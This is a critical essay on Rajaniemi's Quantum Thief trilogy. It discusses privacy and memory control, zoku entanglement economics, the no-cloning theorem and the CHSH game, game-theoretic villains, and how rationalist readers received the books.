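The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a different way to judge gevulot. She argues that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, not on secrecy or personal control. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her illness with a specialist, but not with her employer.

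Gevulot lets each citizen decide what to reveal, but the Oubliette still has plenty of norms. Shops have standard permissions, parks and agoras have different rules, and Isidore thinks it would be rude to mask his emotions completely in front of the Gentleman. Nissenbaum's idea also explains Élodie's betrayal better than personal control does. A daughter might well hold some of her father's keys, but Élodie wronged him by passing them to someone he had never chosen to trust. His own settings could not stop her once she had them.

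### Time, death and the Quiet

A citizen's Watch also holds her money, which is the Time she has left to live. Isidore's is a copper disc with a single hand that counts down. A taxi ride across the city costs him 100 kiloseconds, or nearly 28 hours of his life. Some young people spend their Time quickly on villas and luxuries. Isidore doesn't understand them, since he would rather solve mysteries.

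When a citizen's Time runs out, the Resurrection Men, who look after the city's dead, move her into the Quiet. Some of the Quiet carry the city, while others defend it or do its administrative work. Tuulik supposes that the Quiet are named for their inability to speak, and that living citizens call themselves Nobles because the Revolution gave everyone the rank of the old aristocracy. In Strange Horizons, Clute compared this temporary bondage to science fiction writer Thomas M. Disch's satirical 1974 proposal that adults serve a year of slavery after every four years of freedom.

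Returning to a human body can be difficult. Lindström, who spent almost a century as a Quiet, tells Isidore that the part of her that speaks was busy with "machine things". After a while this seemed normal, and human life felt wrong when she came back. She credits Deveraux and his chocolate with helping her find herself again. Isidore has heard of people who want to be machines again, and says the gogol pirates can arrange it for a price.

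Élodie wants to avoid the Quiet altogether. She says her generation did not cause the city's problems and should be allowed to live forever "properly", as people in the Sobornost do. She has a real grievance, and her boyfriend has exploited it. She also excuses the attack on her father by saying the city will bring him back, as it does everyone. But the Resurrection Men may fail, because the attack has scrambled the exomemory they use to restore people.

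This dependence on exomemory is the design's weak point. A living citizen also has memories in her own brain, which can contradict the official record. Once she dies, the Resurrection Men rebuild her mind from that record, and whoever controls it can decide what she will remember. If someone has changed her past, she can't detect it by searching her memory, because her memory is what they changed. Even Isidore's harmless secret about the affair would presumably disappear when he died, since it never entered exomemory.

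The Gentleman appears to understand the danger. When Isidore learns that he won't become a tzaddik, he guesses that the Gentleman needs a detective who has never been resurrected and can keep secrets from the cryptarchs. The Gentleman replies that the word "cryptarch" does not exist. The masked Gentleman is Raymonde, le Flambeur's former lover. She has been a Quiet herself, so by her own reasoning she can't fully trust her memories.

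### The master key

The cryptarchs, the city's hidden rulers, hold a master key to gevulot. They can alter exomemory and read what citizens have hidden from each other. They have also used the passage through the Quiet to change people's own memories. The citizens remember a Revolution that overthrew a King and freed them. Wolfe quotes a character who describes its ideal as a Mars "where everyone owns their own minds". Isidore discovers that this history is a fabrication. The Oubliette began as a penal colony, and the zoku helped to maintain the kinder story. The King, le Flambeur's other self, arrived as one of the original prisoners and never lost power.

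Given this discovery, Lindström may be grieving for a royal court that never existed when she talks about her chocolate dress. She and Deveraux modelled it on a gown from that court, and she tells Isidore, with a faraway look, that she once wore one like it.

A reader who reviews as attackofthebooks compared the city's networks to the panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the 18th century. Its inmates live in cells around a central tower and can't tell when a guard is watching, so they behave as if one always were. The comparison fits the Oubliette's structure, since somebody at the centre can read every private record. But Bentham's design relies on prisoners fearing the tower, and the Oubliette's citizens don't know that anyone is watching them. The cryptarchs don't need that fear, because they can change what people believe about their own lives.

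Gevulot works reasonably well between citizens. It hides Lindström's feelings from Isidore and Isidore's secrets from his neighbours, but it protects neither of them from whoever runs the infrastructure. The cryptographer Russell Lai similarly warns in Aalto University's *Everyday choices Russell Lai what do swordsmanship and cryptography have in common* that people often assume anything encrypted is secure, when they should ask who has the decryption key.

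The city promises to bring back people who die without warning, so someone else must be able to open their minds. This rules out abolishing the master key and letting each citizen keep her own. Cryptographers can divide a key among five people so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing, which would prevent one ruler from acting alone. But the machine that puts a mind into a new body would still have to read all of it, so a society that wants resurrection has to trust somebody with that machine or find a way to check what it does.

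The novel doesn't reach that kind of reform. As the King falls, he passes his keys to his son, Isidore, and the city begins to break apart. Isidore uses the keys to calm everyone through the Voice, the city's system for making public decisions. He means well and it works, but the Oubliette still has a master key, and Isidore, a young detective who used to break gevulot locks for fun, now holds it.

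## The sequels and the novel's readers, 2012 to 2026

Rajaniemi uses a different theme in each book of the trilogy to explore whether le Flambeur can change. He told Geek Chocolate in 2012 that the first book is about memory, the second about consciousness, and the third about games, in which people have some freedom to choose who they are.

In *The Fractal Prince* (2012), le Flambeur and Mieli travel to Earth. One human city, Sirr, survives there in a desert full of wildcode, runaway nanotechnology that attacks whatever it meets. Uploads without bodies haunt the desert as jinn. A jinni who wants a body tells someone a story, and as the person listens, their brain rebuilds the jinni's mind inside their own. Rajaniemi took the stories within stories from *The Arabian Nights* and, as he explained at the EU-China International Literary Festival, from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter,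 who wrote about structures that refer to themselves. Much as Scheherazade tells stories to stay alive, a mind in the novel stays one mind by telling itself a story about what is happening to it. Rajaniemi said he didn't necessarily believe this theory but liked playing with it.

Tori Truslow, who reviewed the book for Strange Horizons, considered the trading of minds through stories its best idea, but found the flying carpets and jinn bodyguards clichéd and uncomfortably Orientalist. The idea also makes copying more frightening, because a victim in Sirr only has to listen to a story, while a pirate on Mars needs keys or a laser.

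Le Flambeur has come to steal a copy of Matjek Chen, the most powerful Founder. The copy was made when Chen was four, and the boy has spent centuries playing on a simulated beach. By the end of the book, Chen's dragons are devouring Earth, le Flambeur has escaped with the boy, and Mieli is drifting in space, where the zoku pick her up. *The Causal Angel* (2014) begins with le Flambeur trying to steal her back while the Solar System goes to war.

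Isidore uses the master key in the opening chapter, as a favour to le Flambeur. According to TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues plot devices, the zoku elders later destroy Mars, and moments before the end Isidore unlocks every memory in the city so that nobody has to die among strangers.

### What the zoku own

The zoku base their society on shared entanglement, a link between quantum objects that makes their measurements agree more closely than those of ordinary objects could. In Locus' *Hannu Rajaniemi Posthuman Utopias* (2014), Rajaniemi traced the zoku to the theorem that nobody can perfectly duplicate a quantum state, which also gave the first novel its title. He reasoned that entanglement might therefore be their scarce resource.

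The proof of this no-cloning theorem is short and uses a number called the overlap, which describes how alike two quantum states are. It is 1 for identical states and 0 for states that a measurement can always tell apart. For two photons whose polarisations differ by an angle *θ*, it is cos *θ*.

Suppose a machine could turn any quantum state, plus a blank, into two copies of that state. If two states have overlap *x*, the machine's two possible inputs also have overlap *x*, because the blank is the same in both. Each output is a pair of copies, and the overlaps of the parts multiply, so the two possible outputs have overlap *x*². But quantum mechanics keeps the overlap between two possible states of an isolated system constant as they evolve. So *x* must equal *x*², which is true only if *x* is 0 or 1. For photons polarized 45 degrees apart, *x* is about 0.71 and *x*² is 0.5, so the machine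 can't copy both states. A machine can therefore copy states that are fully distinct, as computers copy zeros and ones, but no machine can copy an unknown quantum state.

The theorem does allow someone to move a state, provided the original doesn't survive. This fits the zoku's Realmgates, which turn a traveller into quantum information and send her on at nearly the speed of light.

Each member of a zoku carries jewels that hold entangled states. According to Gwern, the zoku use these states to tell people apart in a world of copies. A pirate who scanned a member's brain would get her memories but not her entanglement, so the copy couldn't pass for her. The pirate could still put the copy to work, though. The no-cloning theorem protects the jewels, but it protects the mind only if you agree with the zoku about what a person is. Mundy Reimer (2020), in *Book Review - The Causal Angel*, summarised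 their view as placing identity in a member's values and relationships within the network, so that the body hardly matters. When a member dies, the others can make her a new body if enough of her jewels survive.

Entanglement also serves as money and rank. A member earns it by doing what the zoku's volition, its combined will, asks of her, and the more she has, the more weight her own requests carry. A newcomer loses little by ignoring the volition, but an elder can hardly ignore it, because the jewels have been shaping her all along. SFcrowsnest's *The Causal Angel by Hannu Rajaniemi (book review)* quotes a passage in which le Flambeur fears that Mieli will rise quickly through the ranks and become "trapped inside her role". Reimer compared the system to upvotes on Reddit, which also reward people for agreeing with the crowd.

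In the first chapter, which the publisher released as *The Causal Angel (Excerpt)* (Rajaniemi, 2014), le Flambeur manipulates the traffic-managing zoku to delay the ship taking Mieli to Saturn. He secretly starts a conflict over flight paths and earns entanglement from the zoku by resolving it. Then he signs up other ships to a scheme that skims a little of whatever they earn, under a contract so complex that checking it would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. He uses the proceeds to bid up the fast routes until the zoku moves Mieli's ship to a slow one. The zoku's members have no choice, since "their jewels force them to follow the zoku volition". He gains about a week, but also sets off a battle between ships that had nothing to do with him.

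A zoku member at least chooses to join, whereas few gogols had a choice. But by the time she might want to leave, the jewels have changed what she wants. In the first novel, the pellegrini changed what Mieli wanted by touching her cheek, and the main difference is that the touch worked faster. Gwern notes that one of the zoku elders is looking for a way to want something other than the good of the zoku.

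### Dragons

Readers disagree about whether this world contains superhuman artificial intelligence. Karan Gill's *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince / Jean le Flambeur* describes artificial minds, in its entry on gogols, as almost indistinguishable from uploaded ones. Its entry on dragons describes a failed Sobornost attempt to improve on the human mind, which produced things with no consciousness or sense of self. Rajaniemi's premise is that uploading comes before full artificial intelligence, or that such intelligence proves impossible, which could suggest that this world contains none.

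*The Causal Angel* establishes that dragons exist, that Chen made them, and that they have eaten Earth. Nobody in the trilogy has an artificial mind that is both more powerful than a human one and safe to use.

Gwern describes the danger as unlimited optimisation. A dragon sacrifices every human value to power and growth, so its victory would be worth nothing even to the people who released it. All the factions therefore keep to a fragile ban and treat dragons roughly as we treat nuclear weapons. Because a dragon may eat whoever releases it, this ban should be easier to keep than a truce in the Dilemma Prison, where shooting is always the better choice. But the ban fails as soon as one ruler wants something enough to take that risk, as Chen does.

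The ban also has a literary purpose. SelfAwarePatterns reports that Rajaniemi, in an interview, called dragons a useful plot device for keeping the story among human-like characters, and said he didn't necessarily expect the future to look like that. Gwern compares this with a problem the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge faced. When Vinge proposed a story about a human with superhuman intelligence, the editor John W. Campbell replied, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge later invented physics that rules out superhuman minds in parts of the galaxy, while Rajaniemi lets them exist but makes everyone too frightened to use them.

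Gwern describes the trilogy's ideas as "pre-deep-learning", and the order in which its technologies arrive has dated. By 2026, AI systems write software and prove theorems, but nobody has uploaded a person. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

### A person is what she wants

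If anyone can copy a mind, a ruler with a million copies needs to know which of them to trust, but thieves can copy keys and extract passwords. Gwern argues that Rajaniemi's answer is desire, because anyone who will always want the same thing as you is, for practical purposes, you. Someone who lasts forever through such copies can therefore never want anything else. The Founders prove who they are with codes made from the memories that fixed their desires. Chen remembers watching his father's assassination, which left him determined to defeat death. Joséphine Pellegrini remembers wishing, as she died and her upload began, that le Flambeur would come back to her.

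Chen fits this reading well. The Worlds Without End review of *The Fractal Prince* also traced his motives to a childhood trauma that he never outgrew, even after becoming comparable to a god. The stolen boy, a copy of Chen made before the trauma, supports the reading too, because he has no wish to conquer anything. Le Flambeur could make the boy forget the past few days and put him back on his beach, but refuses to turn him into "an edited gogol like me". He treats the boy as somebody new, though he still flinches at the boy's blue eyes, which are those of the man who once took le Flambeur's brain apart.

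According to TV Tropes, the other Founders program their gogols to feel religious awe towards them, and even do this to later copies of themselves. They wouldn't need to if a shared desire were enough to guarantee loyalty. Some copy-clans are also at war with themselves, which makes sense given what the copies want. All the chens can work together to abolish death, because if one succeeds, they all benefit. But if every pellegrini wants le Flambeur to come back to *her*, they are rivals.

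The Founders' codes aren't secure either. In *The Fractal Prince*, le Flambeur captures the code of the Founder Sumanguru, who desires blood, fire and enemies to destroy. Le Flambeur can use the code without sharing those desires.

In the third book, an earlier, more ruthless le Flambeur turns out to have got himself locked in the Dilemma Prison on purpose. He wanted the Kaminari Jewel, a relic that can rewrite the laws of physics but works only for someone with worthy ideals, and he hoped the Prison would turn him into such a person. The Prison changes him so much that when he learns that he and Pellegrini caused the collapse of civilisation on Earth, he rejects his earlier self and abandons the plan.

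If desire makes the person, then the old thief arranged his own death and a kinder man left the Prison. Gwern avoids this conclusion by giving le Flambeur a desire that survives any change, which is to escape whatever he is inside, including his own character. The idea is attractive, and the trilogy repeats the line "There is always a way out" often enough to support it. But the theory is hard to test on le Flambeur, because almost anything he did would count as an escape from something. When Isidore asks why he is risking himself for Mieli, he answers that it's the kind of thing Jean le Flambeur would do, which sounds more like living up to a role than obeying a fixed desire.

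The futurist Anders Sandberg takes a less gloomy view of living forever. He has said that he is happy to become a different person over a very long life, so long as he endorses every step. A reader on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, compared this with Gwern's theory and had mixed feelings. The reader had endorsed every step since childhood, but their childhood self would have been horrified by the result.

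### The last defection

By the third book the All-Defector, the Prison's monster, has absorbed Chen and his whole copy-clan, and it wants the Kaminari Jewel too. It reasons that other universes may exist, and that somebody in one of them could rewrite that universe's physics so that it expands as fast as possible and erases the others before they notice. It concludes that the only safe move is to do this first.

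This is the prisoner's dilemma again, without the features that made cooperation possible in Axelrod's tournaments. The universes interact only once, with no communication and no chance to retaliate after losing. The All-Defector also treats our survival as evidence that nobody else has managed it yet. That evidence is weak, because anyone able to think about the question lives in a universe that has survived so far, however dangerous the others are.

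The All-Defector wins by modelling its opponents accurately enough to predict them. In the end, le Flambeur makes it model him so well that the simulated le Flambeurs break out of the simulation. Reimer saw the trick coming "a mile-away", but it follows from what the trilogy has said about gogols, since a sufficiently accurate model of le Flambeur is also an escape artist. The SFcrowsnest reviewer was more disappointed by what the villain did to the Sobornost, which dwindles from an adversary with a "mad, magnificent folly of a plan" to somebody else's stormtroopers.

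Mieli, whose ideals are pure enough, uses the Jewel. The Jewel carries the zoku into a new universe better suited to games and leaves the Sobornost in one without quantum uncertainty, where it can pursue the Great Common Task. Gwern reads the last scene as a door opening for every le Flambeur, including the millions whom Mieli left in the Prison. TV Tropes describes only the Jewel or the pellegrini rescuing one more le Flambeur. On Gwern's reading, the ending repairs the injustice of the first chapter for one man's copies, but it does nothing similar for the trillion gogols, whose owners no longer have a serious enemy.

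### Real physics, poorly signposted

Critics had complained that the first novel explains too little, and they complained more about the second. Truslow thought that important plot points risked getting lost in "technobabble", and quoted from a space battle that begins in the shadow of a cosmic string. *A Puzzle Box of a Quest Fantasy*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, also mentions the battle. Its critic finished the book feeling "more than a little lost, and perhaps somewhat inadequate".

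Gwern replies that most of the technical material sounds like nonsense but is real. This answers readers who think the science is fake, but not those who can't follow the plot. The best example is the zoku, whom some readers accuse of using entanglement to send messages faster than light, which physics forbids. Gwern says they use it only to coordinate, and the third book supports this. When le Flambeur calls Isidore from several light-minutes away, he has to slow down his own mind so that the delays don't bother him.

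The CHSH game, a standard puzzle, shows how entanglement can help people coordinate without communicating. Two players are on ships too far apart to talk. A referee sends each player a random colour, red or blue, and each must immediately answer 0 or 1. They win if their answers match, except that when both see red, their answers must differ.

If both ships always answer 0, they win three times in four, and no ordinary plan does better. To win in all four cases, the first ship's answer to blue must match both of the second ship's answers, so the second ship must give the same answer to both colors. The first ship's answer to red must match the second's answer to blue, so it also matches the second's answer to red. But when both ships get red, their answers need to differ. Rolling shared dice in advance doesn't help, because the dice only choose among plans that each fail in at least one case.

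Each ship now gets one photon from an entangled pair. If the ships measure polarisation at angles that differ by *d*, their results agree with probability cos² *d*. The first ship measures at 0° for blue and 45° for red, and the second at 22.5° for blue and −22.5° for red.

| Colours (first, second) | Angle between measurements | Answers must | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, blue | 22.5° | Match | cos² 22.5° ≈ 85% |
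| Blue, red | 22.5° | Match | cos² 22.5° ≈ 85% |
| Red, blue | 22.5° | Match | cos² 22.5° ≈ 85% |
| Red, red | 67.5° | Differ | 1 − cos² 67.5° ≈ 85% |

Neither ship learns anything from its photon about the other's colour, because its answers look like fair coin tosses whatever the other ship does. But together they win about 85% of the time. Each round uses up a pair of photons, so entanglement is a sensible thing to hoard and spend. Rajaniemi invented the idea that entanglement measures how well you have served your guild.

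Gwern's bibliography for the review includes papers on quantum auctions and on entanglement in prisoner's dilemmas played across networks, so the zoku have some basis in real research. The review also says the ideal reader would know the "zero-determinant" strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, but wrongly dates their discovery to around 2008. William Press and Freeman Dyson published the main paper in 2012, two years after *The Quantum Thief*, so only the later books could have drawn on it.

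Press and Dyson showed that one player can force a fixed relation between the two scores, which allows a form of extortion subtler than anything the All-Defector does. With the payoffs used earlier for the Prison, one such strategy is to hold fire with probability 11/13 after neither of you shot, 1/2 after only your opponent shot, 7/26 after only you shot, and 0 after you both shot. Whatever your opponent does, your long-run average gain above the 1 point for mutual shooting will be three times hers. She does best by always holding fire, which earns her about 1.9 points a game and you about 3.7.

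Rajaniemi could have prevented some of the confusion. Gwern points out that Peter Watts adds references to his novels and Greg Egan explains his invented physics at length, but Rajaniemi leaves readers to guess which of his strange words are real.

### The readers it was made for

Transhumanists were early fans of the trilogy. In *Sci-Fi Author Hannu Rajaniemi on his Quantum Thief Trilogy* (Danaylov, 2014), the host of a podcast about the singularity said people had suggested Rajaniemi as a guest many times. The host also introduced him as a fellow alumnus of Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school for enthusiasts of fast-moving technology.

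Gwern read the first novel in May 2014 and recommended it in a LessWrong media thread that June as "Accelerando meets Lupin". (*Accelerando* is Charles Stross's 2005 novel about the singularity.) The sequels left Gwern too confused to write a proper review, and made sense only on a second reading in August 2022, during a bout of COVID. Rajaniemi wrote on Twitter that the resulting essay "perfectly nails the emotional core of the trilogy", had found references he thought nobody would ever spot, and might be his favourite review of all time. His approval is good evidence that he meant the books to be about escaping from oneself, though it doesn't make Gwern's theory of identity correct.

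Later comments on LessWrong are warm and a little possessive. One reader, who had come to the trilogy around 2015 through Stross's praise, said they had never read fiction aimed so closely at their own group and had feared that nobody outside it would get the references. Another told fellow users that the book was for a very particular audience, which might be them. Readers elsewhere also collected references. Lewyland (2015), a reader's blog, lists Frances Yates's *The Art of Memory* among Rajaniemi's influences, which supports Clute's comparison of the first novel to a memory theatre.

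Some of the references come from the community around LessWrong. Reimer recognised "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", a proposal by the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a powerful AI should do what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. Reimer also noticed Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about choosing when someone has already predicted your choice, and wondered who had influenced whom. Rajaniemi borrowed Yudkowsky's idea from the rationalists. These comments show that some rationalists loved the books, but not that the books changed what rationalists thought.

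LessWrong's readers also have their own genre, rational fiction. Its fans on the Reddit forum r/rational expect a world with consistent rules, characters who solve problems by thinking, and factions that fight because they value different things. They dislike events that happen only to advance the plot. The best-known example is Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he began publishing online in 2010.

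*The Quantum Thief* fits much of the description of rational fiction. The Sobornost and the zoku fight over whether anything should last forever, and both sides have reasonable arguments. Isidore solves the chocolatier's murder by reasoning from small clues. But many fans of the genre also want a fair chance to solve the puzzle before the hero does, and Rajaniemi, who cared more about surprise, rarely gives them one. A reader who is still working out what a gogol is can't work out how to use one in a heist. The trilogy's ending is further from rational fiction, because an all-powerful jewel rescues whoever deserves it.
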